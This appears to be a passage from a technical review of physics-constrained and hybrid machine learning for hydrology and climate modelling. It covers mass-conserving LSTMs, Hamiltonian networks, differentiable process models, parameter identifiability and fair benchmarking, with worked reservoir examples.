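The remainder method closes the balance within a single prediction. A model that runs for years also has to carry its water correctly from one day to the next. An ordinary LSTM can add any amount to its hidden states or remove any amount from them. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, replaced those additions with transfers. Each memory cell of the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) is a store of water. Rain is the conserved input, and temperature, sunlight and other weather variables only control the gates. With c for the water in the stores, x for the rain and ⊙ for multiplication store by store, one day's calculation is

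m = R c + i x
h = o ⊙ m
c(next) = (1 − o) ⊙ m

The matrix R moves water between stores, i divides the rain among them, o is the fraction that each store releases, and h is the released water.

The sums stay constant because of how the model calculates R, i and o. The shares in i come from a softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the shares are positive and sum to 1. Each column of R lists where one store's water goes, and a softmax also makes each column sum to 1. Each entry of o is between 0 and 1, so a store keeps exactly what it does not release.

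Suppose the reservoir holds 100 mm in two stores, with 80 mm in one that feeds the river and 20 mm in one that feeds evaporation.

| Step | River store (mm) | Evaporation store (mm) | Total (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of day | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| River store passes on 5% of its water, the other 80% | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Rain of 10 mm, split 80% to 20% | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Release of 5% and 20% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
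| Left in store | 95 | 8 | 103 |

Other shares would give different flows, but the water released and the water left would always add up to 110 mm. Hoedt and colleagues proved by induction that, over any number of days, the water in store equals the initial water plus all inputs minus all outputs.

The mass-conserving perceptron is a smaller unit built on the same principle. Wang and Gupta (2023) introduced it in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*. It has a single store X, an output gate G_O and a loss gate G_L, and it keeps whatever the gates do not release:

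X(next) = (1 − G_O − G_L) X + rain

With G_O = 0.05 and G_L = 0.02, the reservoir releases 5 mm to the river and 2 mm to the air. It keeps 93 mm, and the day's 10 mm of input brings it to 103 mm. A constant G_O of 0.05 is the drainage rule Q = S/k with k = 20. The perceptron can instead use one small network to compute G_O from the current storage and another to compute G_L from storage and the evaporative demand of the air. The model then learns the drainage rule from data and keeps the water balance exact. Modellers can connect several of these units. Wang and Gupta (2024) found in *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* that three stores and two main flow paths captured the dominant behaviour of the Leaf River in Mississippi.

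In 2021, Hoedt and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten mass-conserving LSTMs (MC-LSTMs) with an ensemble of ten ordinary LSTMs on 447 American river basins. The median NSE was 0.744 for the MC-LSTM and 0.763 for the ordinary LSTM, while the best of the other mass-conserving models scored 0.676. On the highest 2% of flows, the MC-LSTM underestimated volume by 14.7% and the ordinary LSTM by 15.7%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it made the MC-LSTM the best flood model on that benchmark at the time. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted separate perceptron models to 513 American catchments and reported performance comparable to LSTMs.

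### A closed budget with the wrong flows inside

These cells conserve water, but they don't guarantee that it goes to the right place. Rain and river flow are usually the only measurements in training, so the model needs a channel for water that leaves in other ways, mainly by evaporation, and nothing in the structure limits that channel to evaporation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, modeled a mountain watershed in Colorado where most of the year's water falls as snow and reaches the river in May and June. They divided its 3,688 km² into a grid of 4 km cells, gave each cell its own mass-conserving stores, and trained the model only on river flow at two gauges. With strict conservation, the model's NSE at the outlet was 0.76, close to the 0.78 of an established process-based model.

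Despite the model's score, the loss channel did not behave like evaporation. It began to rise in November and peaked around February, while the snowpack kept growing until about April. In summer, when evaporation from the high ridges is greatest, the channel was almost empty. Its monthly values had a correlation above 0.9 with precipitation, but a weak or negative one with simulated evaporation. The model was removing winter snow through the loss channel instead of storing it for spring, so it ran short of water during the melt and underestimated the June flow.

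The strict model's settings probably contributed. Each prediction started with empty stores and used only the previous 60 days of weather, so a forecast for mid-June could not draw on January's snow even if the gates had kept it. A mass-conserving structure can represent snow correctly, though conserving mass does not guarantee that it will. In one basin, Hoedt and colleagues found four MC-LSTM cells whose combined water had a correlation of at least 0.91 with an independent snow model, although the training data contained no snow measurements.

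### Outputs in a fixed order

Some rules concern order instead of totals. Water density in a lake should never fall with depth, and the 2017 lake network encouraged this with a penalty. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, built the rule into an LSTM that steps down through the lake instead of forward through time. At each depth d, it predicts only an increase in density and adds it to the density above:

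ρ(d) = ρ(d − 1) + max(0, z)

Here z is the network's raw output. If the density at one depth is 999.53 kg/m³ and z is 0.20, the density at the next depth is 999.73 kg/m³. If z is −0.30, the increase is zero and the density stays at 999.53 kg/m³.

Daw and colleagues preferred this to a penalty mainly because they wanted to estimate uncertainty. A common way to get a range of predictions from one network is Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times, each time with a few randomly chosen connections switched off, and measures the spread. A network trained with a penalty follows the rule only through the exact values of its weights, so small random changes can break it. They found that dropout easily broke the ordering in such networks. In the new design, the column is ordered whatever the weights are, so every sample obeys the density rule.

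The guarantee covers density but not temperature, the final output. Water just below 4 °C can have the same density as water just above 4 °C, so density alone does not determine temperature. Daw and colleagues therefore added a small ordinary network that predicts temperature from density and the other inputs. Nothing forces the predicted temperature to match the density that network receives. It could assign 12 °C to one layer and 13 °C to a layer below with a higher predicted density. Converting those temperatures back to density would put lighter water underneath.

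A model can also learn to order temperatures by depth without a rule built into its structure. *LakeFM* (2026), a general model trained on many kinds of lake data, had no training objective for temperature order. Yet in a large majority of 100 simulated lakes, it predicted warmer water below colder water less often than Chronos 2, a general-purpose forecasting model. Fewer violations are useful, but they don't guarantee the correct order in a new lake, as a built-in rule does.

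### Symmetry built into the layers

A symmetry is a change to the input that should change the output in a known way. If f is the model and g is the change, the model is equivariant when

f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

A model is equivariant if changing the input and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then making the corresponding change to the output. It is invariant if changing the input leaves the output the same, so that f(g(x)) = f(x).

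Suppose a layer acts on four points around a loop, replacing each value with half of itself plus half of the value to its left. It turns 0, 10, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 5, 0. Shifting the input one place to the right, to 0, 0, 10, 0, gives 0, 0, 5, 5, which is the first result shifted one place to the right. The layer is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same two weights at every point. Training can change the weights, but cannot make the layer treat one point differently from another. The sum of the four outputs is invariant to shifts, and is 10 in both cases.

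Equivariance guarantees only how predictions for related inputs compare, so an equivariant layer can be consistently wrong everywhere. It is also harmful if the real system lacks the symmetry. As Hoedt and colleagues point out, the MC-LSTM is equivariant to scale. Its gates depend on the weather variables and on the proportions of water in the stores, but not on the total amount, so doubling all the rain and the initial storage while changing nothing else exactly doubles every predicted flow. Real catchments often do not behave like this, because wet ground absorbs less and sends a larger share of a big storm to the river. The Colorado model's gates also receive the rainfall and a small part of the actual storage, which removes the exact symmetry, and the perceptron's output gate can depend on storage directly.

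### Networks that conserve a learned energy

A swinging pendulum without friction keeps its total energy. An ordinary network that predicts the pendulum's motion makes a small error at every step, and over a long simulation the energy drifts up or down. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, removed this drift by borrowing the form of the equations from Hamiltonian mechanics. There, the position q and momentum p of a system determine a single number H(q, p), usually the total energy, and the motion follows from how H changes with each of them:

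dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, H = (q² + p²)/2. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, and the mass oscillates forever.

A Hamiltonian neural network takes q and p and outputs one number, H_θ, where θ stands for the weights. Software differentiates that number with respect to q and p, and the derivatives serve as the predicted rates of change. Training makes them match the observed rates:

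loss = ‖∂H_θ/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂H_θ/∂q + dp/dt‖

The loss contains no energy measurements. Conservation follows from the structure. Along any path that the model predicts, the chain rule gives

dH_θ/dt = (∂H_θ/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H_θ/∂p)(dp/dt)

Replacing dq/dt and dp/dt with the model's own rates gives

dH_θ/dt = (∂H_θ/∂q)(∂H_θ/∂p) − (∂H_θ/∂p)(∂H_θ/∂q) = 0

The two products are equal, so H_θ stays constant. The derivation holds for any weights, so an untrained network with random weights conserves its own H_θ as well as a trained one does.

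The model therefore conserves the learned quantity, which need not be the true energy. Suppose training on the spring produces H_θ = (q² + 1.1p²)/2. Starting from q = 1 and p = 0, the predicted path reaches q = 0 with p² = 1/1.1, so the true energy falls from 0.5 to about 0.455 and then rises again. This error of up to about 9% repeats with each swing but does not build up. The proof also assumes continuous time, while a computer simulates motion in steps. With the simplest stepping method and a step of 0.1, a spring simulated from the exact equations gains 1% of its energy at every step. Greydanus and colleagues used a much more accurate method with a very small error tolerance.

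On a simulated spring and pendulum, with 25 noisy training trajectories each, their network fitted individual points about as well as an ordinary network but kept the energy much closer to its true value over long simulations. On two bodies orbiting each other, its prediction losses were about ten times lower than the ordinary network's, and its energy error was several orders of magnitude lower. Energy conservation may not be the cause of these gains.

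Hamiltonian networks do not account for friction. When Greydanus and colleagues trained one on measurements of a real pendulum that was slowly losing energy, its predictions still conserved energy. Hoedt and colleagues' MC-LSTM moves energy between a kinetic and a potential store and lets friction remove some of it. Over 120 simulated data sets, its mean squared error was 0.01, against 0.07 for an ordinary LSTM, and without friction it did about as well as a Hamiltonian network. For systems whose constraints do not come from a conservation law, *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) computes the known part of the motion from equations, learns only the rest, and adjusts the predicted state to satisfy the constraint.

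### Hard and soft constraints when the law or the data are imperfect

*Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025), a review, recommends considering hard constraints first and turning to soft ones when the requirement is not strict, when a hard constraint is difficult or very cumbersome to build, as it is for many differential equations, or when it slows training badly. *ENFORCE* (2025) adds that a penalty can express a constraint of any complexity. These reasons mostly concern convenience, but the choice matters more when the law leaves something out or the measurements do not balance.

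The reservoir described earlier leaks 1 mm a day through its bed. On a day with 10 mm of rain, it loses 2 mm to evaporation and 5 mm to outflow, and its storage rises by 2 mm. A model with a hard balance that omits the leak must add the missing millimetre to evaporation, outflow or storage. If the training data include outflow and storage but not evaporation, the model can match both measurements exactly and still satisfy the balance by predicting 3 mm of evaporation, which is 50% too high. If the data include all three, the smallest total squared error comes from raising each prediction by a third of a millimetre. With a light penalty instead of a hard balance, the predictions would violate the balance by nearly 1 mm, which would be a clue that it lacks a term.

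Unrecorded inflow is a harder problem than unrecorded loss. A free loss channel can account for water missing from the river, but a model that strictly conserves water cannot release water it never received. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain and snow falls in a year, 350 mm evaporates, and 650 mm reaches the river, but wind blows snow past the gauge, which records only 600 mm. A model that conserves the recorded amount can send at most 600 mm to the river, plus any water it had already stored.

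The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that errors like these might explain why LSTMs beat models with a closed water balance. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using 530 American basins and two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ, mostly in the east. They compared an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model, an established process-based model that they calibrated separately for each basin. The table gives the median NSE.

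| Model | Daymet rainfall | NLDAS rainfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento model | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Enforcing a strict mass balance lowered the network's score by 0.01 at most, while the Sacramento model scored 0.07 to 0.12 below the LSTM, so errors in the balance explain little of the gap. Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the east, and there the Sacramento model predicted far too much river flow over the decade. The MC-LSTM also conserves mass, but it avoided this error because it could learn to send the surplus through its loss channel. Overstated rain is the easier case for such a model, so this experiment is weaker evidence about basins where the gauges miss much of the snow.

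One remedy is to relax the constraint where the builder expects errors. An early account of the mass-conserving LSTM, *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative*, recommended excluding some outflows from the predicted river flow so that the model could estimate unmeasured losses. The perceptron can have an extra gate that lets water in as well as out, for example to represent groundwater crossing the catchment boundary.

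In the Colorado watershed, Wang and colleagues tried a relaxed model with a gate of this kind. The NSE of the predicted flow rose from 0.76 to 0.81 at the outlet and from 0.77 to 0.86 upstream. The relaxed model was also larger and used 180 days of weather instead of 60, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. The gate removed water in winter and added it in May and June, which suggests that it was mainly replacing snow that the model had removed earlier, not supplying water that the gauges had missed. Relaxing the balance also made the water budget harder to interpret.

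*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a middle way by treating the law as a measurement with its own error. In the penalty example, the network predicted an outflow of 5 mm and a storage of 100 mm, which left 3 mm unaccounted for. Suppose the typical error is 1 mm for the outflow and 2 mm for the storage, giving variances of 1 and 4. If the balance is exact, the standard rule for combining uncertain quantities divides the 3 mm in proportion to the variances, adding 0.6 mm to the outflow and 2.4 mm to the storage, and the balance closes. If the balance itself has a typical error of 2 mm, its variance of 4 is included in the division. The outflow then rises by 0.33 mm and the storage by 1.33 mm, and 1.33 mm stays unexplained. The builder still has to decide how far to trust the balance, but can do so by setting its typical error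 in millimetres, based on what is known about the rain gauges.

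## Joining a neural network to a scientific model

Mass-conserving cells enforce one law exactly and learn everything else from data. Modelers who trust more of the science can keep a whole process-based model, with its stores, flows and parameters, and have a neural network do part of the calculation. The table uses the reservoir to illustrate the continuum of hybrid models that Karpatne and colleagues describe, with the designs that rely most on the network at the top.

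| What the network does | The reservoir's calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Takes the simulator's output as an extra input | Q = network(weather, S/k) |
| Learns the simulator's error | Q = S/k + network(weather) |
| Supplies a parameter | Q = S/k, with k = network(soil, slope, weather) |
| Replaces one uncertain term | S(next) = S + P − network(weather, S) − S/k |

The 2017 lake network took GLM's simulated temperatures as an extra input. A network like this can correct the simulator's output in any way that helps fit the data. If someone has set k to 10 days when the true value is 20, the simulated outflow starts at twice the true value, and the network can learn to halve it. It can also learn to ignore the simulation. The builder needs only a file of simulated values, so the simulator can be old code that nobody wants to modify.

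A network that learns the simulator's error has less to learn when the simulator is good. With 100 mm in store and k wrongly set to 10, the simulator predicts 10 mm of outflow and the network learns to subtract 5 mm. But if the simulator runs separately, its store still loses the full 10 mm and ends the day at 98 mm instead of 103. The corrected outflow is right, but 5 mm of water is missing from the store. Feeding the correction back into the store avoids this, but requires running the network and the simulator together.

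When the network supplies a parameter, the equations compute the outflow and track the water. Builders usually limit the parameter to a plausible range. For example, the network might output a number between 0 and 1, which a fixed formula converts to a k between 5 and 50 days. An output of one third then gives 20 days. In the last row of the table, the network computes evaporation, which hydrologists find hard to model, while the drainage rule and the water balance stay the same.

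### How an error in the outflow reaches the network

Nobody measures k, so a network that supplies it has no correct answers to learn from. It has to learn from errors in the outflow, which means that training must work out how a change in k would have changed every later outflow. Vrugt, Frame and Bollman (2026), in *Reclaiming First Principles*, set out the calculation for conventional river models. It is the chain rule, summed over the days of the record:

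∂loss/∂k = sum over days of (∂loss/∂Q) × (∂Q/∂k)

For the reservoir, Q = S/k, and storage itself depends on k because of all the water that has already drained. Differentiating the two equations gives

∂Q/∂k = (1/k) ∂S/∂k − S/k²
∂S(next)/∂k = (1 − 1/k) ∂S/∂k + S/k²

On the first day, S is 100 mm, k is 20 days and ∂S/∂k is zero, because the starting storage does not depend on k. So ∂Q/∂k = −100/400 = −0.25. Raising k by one day would lower the outflow by about 0.25 mm, and that water would stay in the store. On the second day, storage is 103 mm and ∂Q/∂k = 0.25/20 − 103/400 = −0.245. The slower drainage still lowers the outflow, but the water held back on the first day offsets a little of that reduction.

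Suppose the model predicts 5.15 mm on the second day and the gauge measures 6 mm. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to Q is 5.15 − 6 = −0.85, and this day contributes (−0.85) × (−0.245) = 0.21 to the gradient. This is positive, so a smaller k would reduce the loss, as expected when a reservoir drains too slowly. If a network produces k, multiplying by ∂k/∂w gives the day's contribution to the gradient for each weight w.

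Vrugt and colleagues calculate the derivatives forwards, in the same run as the stores. A model with 5 stores and 10 parameters then becomes a system of 55 equations. The amount of computation grows with the number of parameters, so this method suits a conventional river model but not a network with a hundred thousand weights. Most hybrids therefore use software that records every step of the simulation, then applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, which gives the derivatives for all the weights in one pass. Vrugt and colleagues object that the software hides the hydrology and can use far more memory than necessary. A process-based model written so that software can differentiate it is called a differentiable model.

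### River-flow models with learned parameters

HBV is a Swedish river model with stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. Feng and colleagues rewrote it in differentiable form in 2022 and trained networks to supply its parameters. The national flood model by Yang and colleagues builds on that work. One network takes the weather and the climate, vegetation, terrain, soil and geology of each small basin, typically about 7 km², and outputs HBV's parameters for that basin. Another takes the slope, length and other features of each stretch of river and outputs the parameters that control how fast water travels along it.

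Gauges measure only the combined flow from many basins upstream. The error at a gauge therefore passes back through the equations for the river channels, then through HBV's stores in each basin, and finally into both networks. To capture slow stores such as groundwater, the model runs for 351 days in daily steps and then for 336 hours in hourly steps. Because the networks are the same everywhere, training on a gauge in one state can improve the parameters in another.

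At 2,831 gauges, the hybrid had a median hourly NSE of 0.683, compared with 0.461 for the National Water Model. It did worst in dry regions, with a median of 0.343 in the most arid basins and 0.729 in humid ones. The learned parameters also vary geographically in plausible ways, with soils that hold more water in the seasonally dry interior West than in the humid East, and channels that are rougher in the mountains than in the lowlands. Yang and colleagues say these patterns support the parameters' physical meaning but don't directly validate it.

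Some differentiable models let the network change parameters every day. According to *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026), daily parameters added only 0.018 to the median NSE of Feng and colleagues' model. That model, which averaged sixteen copies of HBV running in parallel, came within 0.02 of an LSTM. The averaging seems to have helped more than the daily parameters. In another study that Xia cites, sixteen copies with constant parameters scored 0.71 and a single copy scored 0.63.

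Xia then built a process-based model without a network that adjusts parameters every day, using AI agents to help test refinements to its equations. It has 35 constant parameters per catchment. On 593 American catchments it had a median NSE of 0.765, against 0.751 and 0.754 for two kinds of LSTM. On 505 Australian catchments not used to develop it, it scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753. On British catchments one of the LSTMs scored slightly higher, and averages of three LSTMs still beat averages of Xia's model by 0.003 to 0.012. A model can therefore come close to an LSTM's accuracy without a daily network, although finding the equations to do so took a lot of work.

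### A weather model with a learned component

Global weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that may be a hundred kilometres or more across. Their dynamical core, the equations for large-scale wind, heat and moisture, works well at that size. Clouds and turbulence are much smaller than a box, so modellers usually represent their average effect with approximate formulas. NeuralGCM, introduced by Kochkov and colleagues in 2024, keeps a dynamical core, in differentiable form, and replaces those formulas with a neural network. At each step the core calculates the large-scale change, and the network adds its estimate of the effects of smaller processes.

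According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), the network learned from 1979 to 2017 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using simulated runs that lasted from 6 hours to 5 days. Runs of several days matter because an error in the network's output changes the weather that the core receives at the next step, and single-step training would not penalise the later effects. Memory limits how long the runs can be. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), which used the same model's gradients to search for starting conditions that lead to worse heatwaves, reports that the memory needed rises rapidly with the number of time steps.

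*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM's forecasts match or beat those of purely data-driven and purely physics-based models, although its grid is coarser than that of a typical climate model. NeuralGCM still depends heavily on its users to supply sea surface temperature and sea ice. The version in the 2025 benchmark has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols, so it can respond to a warming world only through the sea surface temperatures it receives. In both studies, the researchers also fixed the average surface pressure, and effectively the total mass of air, to keep long simulations stable.

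Because the core and the learned part are separate pieces of code, others have recombined them. JAX-GCM, one of the models in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026), joins NeuralGCM's core to a conventional set of formulas instead of a network. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) applies the hybrid approach to the ocean. Its physical parameters are trainable, as is a network that corrects for small-scale processes and numerical errors, so training can fix an error by changing either the parameters or the network.

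### Why the network can take over

The difficulty is easiest to see when the two parts add up:

prediction = physics(x; parameters) + network(x)

A flexible enough network can learn the difference between the physics and the data for almost any value of the physical model's parameters. Suppose the physical model predicts an outflow of S/k, the true outflow is S/20, and the network takes the storage S as an input. With k = 20, the network learns to output zero. With k = 10, it learns −S/20, and with k = 40, it learns S/40. All three combined models predict the same outflow every day, so no amount of outflow data can distinguish them.

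Identifiability is whether the data can determine the value of a parameter, or how much each of two components contributes. In the reservoir model without a network, k is identifiable from a good record of storage and outflow, but adding the network makes it unidentifiable. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes the problem in terms of the loss. If training the network as well as possible gives an equally low loss whatever value the parameter is fixed at, the data have not identified the parameter.

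A network that supplies parameters can cause the same problem, even though it adds nothing directly to the prediction. If k can change every day, it can match any positive flow while storage lasts. With 100 mm in storage, for example, k = 12.5 days gives an outflow of 8 mm. A perfect match is therefore not evidence for the reservoir model. Restricting k to between 5 and 50 days helps a little, because 100 mm of storage could then produce only 2 to 20 mm of outflow, and an observed flow of 30 mm would show that something was wrong.

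In practice the network has to estimate k from the weather and the landscape, without access to the flow it is meant to predict. A good score on new data is therefore evidence that the combined model can predict flow, but that skill may come from the network rather than the equations. Xia notes that networks supplying parameters can fit deliberately damaged hydrological equations almost as well as sound ones.

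In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training data leave undetermined in a real hybrid, a global model of water and carbon. The model's training data include the total water that evaporates from land, but not how that total divides between water that passes through plants (transpiration) and water that evaporates directly from soil and wet leaves. Ten copies trained from different random starts nearly agreed on the share that passes through plants, with a spread of 0.031.

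The team then trained ten copies with an extra objective that pushed their transpiration estimates apart. They adjusted each training step so that, to a first approximation, the extra objective did not affect the fit to the data. The spread rose to 0.491, and every copy still fitted the test data better than the worst copy in the ordinary group. At that spread, one copy could attribute 30% of evaporation to plants and another 79%. The close agreement between random starts had come from the training procedure, since the data allowed the copies to differ far more. Gikalo and colleagues tested one model and one quantity, and they regard the spread as a lower bound because their method pushes apart only neighbouring copies.

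### What the remedies assume

All the remedies add information that the data do not contain, usually an assumption about the missing part of the science. The most common assumption is that the missing part is small. Builders therefore keep the network small, or penalise the size of its output, so that the physics accounts for as much of the data as it can. In the additive reservoir above, this selects k = 20, because the network can output zero only at that value.

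The penalty selects the wrong k when the missing process resembles the known one. Suppose the store drains with k = 25, and a second underground path, which the builder has left out, carries another 1% of the storage each day. At 100 mm of storage, the two flows are 4 mm and 1 mm. The penalty again selects k = 20, because S/20 explains the whole 5 mm and the network's output can be zero. The model predicts the total flow perfectly even though its k is wrong.

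Takeishi proposes a remedy that applies however the two parts are combined. It looks for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. The reasoning is that a wrong physical parameter needs a finely tuned network to compensate for it, so a small change in the weights would spoil the fit. At each training step, the method shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It does not shift the physical parameters, because if the loss were flat in those as well, the data could not determine them.

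The table gives the error in the recovered physical parameters, averaged over five runs. Takeishi simulated the first three systems. The wind tunnel is a real device, and its reference value comes from earlier work.

| System | Plain training | Penalty on weights | Penalty on network's contribution | Flat minima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, from angles | 0.0199 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
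| Reacting chemicals | 0.00093 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Pendulum, from images | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

In the first two systems, the network's output is added to the physics, and the penalties work best. In the other two, the parts combine in more complicated ways, and flat minima work better. An oscillator with a missing cubic force was an exception. The parts are also added there, but penalising the network's output left an error of 0.187, compared with 0.013 with flat minima. Over a limited range of motion, a cubic force looks partly like the linear force already in the equations, so the penalty probably pushed some of it into the wrong term, as with the second underground path.

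More accurate parameter estimates did not always give better predictions. For the pendulum observed through its angles, penalizing the network's output recovered the frequency best but raised the prediction error from 0.09 to 0.43. Takeishi suggests fixing the recovered parameter and then retraining the network alone. The method does not guarantee finding the true parameter, since the correct value depends on what one assumes about the process that produced the data.

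More varied data can help more than additional data of the same kind. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, simulated an epidemic whose transmission rate changes over time. They used standard equations to model how people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered, used a network to supply the transmission rate, and trained only on the number of infectious people. An ordinary hybrid with 34 trainable parameters matched the epidemic curves to within 1.1% but got the transmission rate wrong by 20%.

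The proposed method keeps the network small and selects it partly by how precisely the data determine each weight. With 8 trainable parameters and the same data, it estimated the transmission rate with an error of 0.16%. The network's small size was only part of the reason, because the ordinary procedure had also tried a network of the same shape and recovered the rate less accurately.

They also varied the data. With 80 measurements from one outbreak, the widest confidence interval for any parameter was 474% of that parameter's value. With 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks that started differently, it was 17%. Hydrologists cannot produce rain on demand, but a record that includes droughts and floods may help in the same way. The method assumes that a small network can represent whatever is missing, and they tested it only on simulated systems whose true equations they knew.

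Meta-learning trains a model on many related systems instead of one. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, apply it to pendulums. The known equation describes an ideal swing, and a network has to account for friction and an outside push, which differ between pendulums. For each recording, the model also receives a few other recordings of the same pendulum, and training rewards it for finding hidden variables that explain all of these recordings.

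Ye and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this identifies the network's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation. The number of different systems must exceed the number of hidden factors times the number of statistics that describe each one. The pendulum has three factors (friction and the strength and frequency of the push) with two statistics each, so it needs at least 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In their experiment, the match between the learned and true factors passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

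| Forced, damped pendulum | Penalty on the network (two earlier methods) | Meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the physical parameter | 0.070 and 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Error on the recording used to fit | 0.052 and 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Error from a new starting position | 2.37 and 1.74 | 0.069 |

The methods had similar errors on the recording used for fitting, but from a new starting position the better of the two earlier methods had about 25 times the error of meta-learning. On a simulated double pendulum, however, meta-learning barely improved the estimate of the physical parameter, reducing its error from 0.397 to 0.385. The theorem applies to the network's hidden variables, not to the physical parameters. It also assumes that different settings of the hidden variables always produce different observations, and that someone knows which recordings belong together.

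Expert augmentation, which Wehenkel and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the known equations to create more data. After a first round of training, the builder picks physical parameters outside the range in the data, generates synthetic recordings with the hybrid model, and trains further on those. A model fitted to reservoirs with k between 10 and 30 days could learn to recognise one with k = 60. The method relies on the equations holding at 60 days, and on the first round of training having correctly split the modelling between the equations and the network. If the network had learned part of the drainage that the equations should describe, the synthetic data would contain the same mistake.

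The last remedy estimates the physical effect separately, before or alongside the network. Takeishi mentions that Cohrs and colleagues use double machine learning for some hybrids. This technique predicts both the outcome and the cause from the other variables, then relates the errors in the two predictions. Suppose outflow is S/k plus an unknown effect of the day's weather. On two days with identical weather, storage is 90 and 110 mm and outflow is 5.5 and 6.5 mm. The weather cannot explain the difference, so the extra 20 mm of storage produces the extra 1 mm of outflow, and k is 20. This requires measured storage and a weather effect that does not depend on storage. Anything unrecorded that raises both storage and outflow, such as groundwater from a neighbouring valley, would bias the estimate.

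### Different structures with similar scores

Data may also not determine a model's structure, meaning which stores it has and how water moves between them. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) built two families of models from mass-conserving perceptrons, the single-store units described earlier, and trained them separately on each of 513 American catchments. In the hydrological family, they fixed the paths in advance, so that snowmelt, for example, either passed through a soil store or went straight to the river. In the network family, the stores ran in parallel and a learned weighting combined their outflows.

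For each catchment they selected the best structure from each family. The two structures matched in only 173 of the 513 catchments (34%), but they had the same number of stores, either one or two, in 386 (75%).

Much of the agreement in the second figure reflects how often two stores came out best in both families. Wang and Gupta's counts imply that two stores won in 338 catchments in the hydrological family and in 437 in the network family. Two unrelated choices with those frequencies would agree in about 61% of catchments. The data do still seem to carry some information about the number of stores.

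Accuracy rose with a second store but improved little with more. Wang and Gupta used a score that combines correlation, variability and bias, with 1 for a perfect prediction. When they also allowed small LSTMs and larger networks of perceptrons, the median score was 0.83 with one store, 0.89 with up to two and 0.90 with up to five. The average number of trainable parameters rose from about 36 with up to two stores to 117 with up to five. Wang and Gupta split the record so that training and test days had similar flows instead of holding out separate years, which probably makes all these scores somewhat optimistic.

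Letting one store's gates respond to the contents of another improved the predictions more than adding stores did. Perceptron models with at most two connected stores had a median of 0.87, against 0.85 for models with up to five unconnected stores. The connection passes information but no water, so a store labelled "soil" may release water according to how much snow the other store holds. Training on river flow can also change what a store represents, and Wang and Gupta warn against treating the two stores as literal snow and soil. They recommend training and testing such models on measurements of snow, soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation as well as river flow.

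## Measuring how much the theory improves predictions

Wang and Gupta could rank their model structures because they trained every candidate on the same catchments and scored them all the same way. Measuring how much a theory improves a model's predictions requires the same consistency. The basic experiment is to train a model twice, once with the theory and once without, and compare the errors on held-out data.

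### One model, trained with and without the theory

Suppose a network predicts the reservoir's outflow with a typical error of 0.60 mm a day, and adding a water-balance penalty lowers that to 0.50 mm. The penalty appears to reduce the error by 0.10 mm. This comparison is simple because setting λ to zero removes the theory and changes nothing else. For pretraining, the comparison model is the same network started from random weights. Hybrids are harder to test because removing the reservoir equations also changes the number of weights and the inputs they receive, so the builder has to find the best size for the remaining network.

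Tuning alone can produce a gain. A penalty adds a setting, λ, and a builder may try 20 values of it but train the plain network only once. Suppose the penalty has no effect and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. The best of 20 runs will then beat the average run by about 0.09 mm, which is nearly all of the apparent gain. To prevent this, the builder gives both models the same number of attempts, chooses among the attempts on a separate validation set, and uses the test data only at the end.

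Random starts matter for the same reason. With one run of each model, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.07 mm, so a gain of 0.10 mm could easily be luck. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.02 mm.

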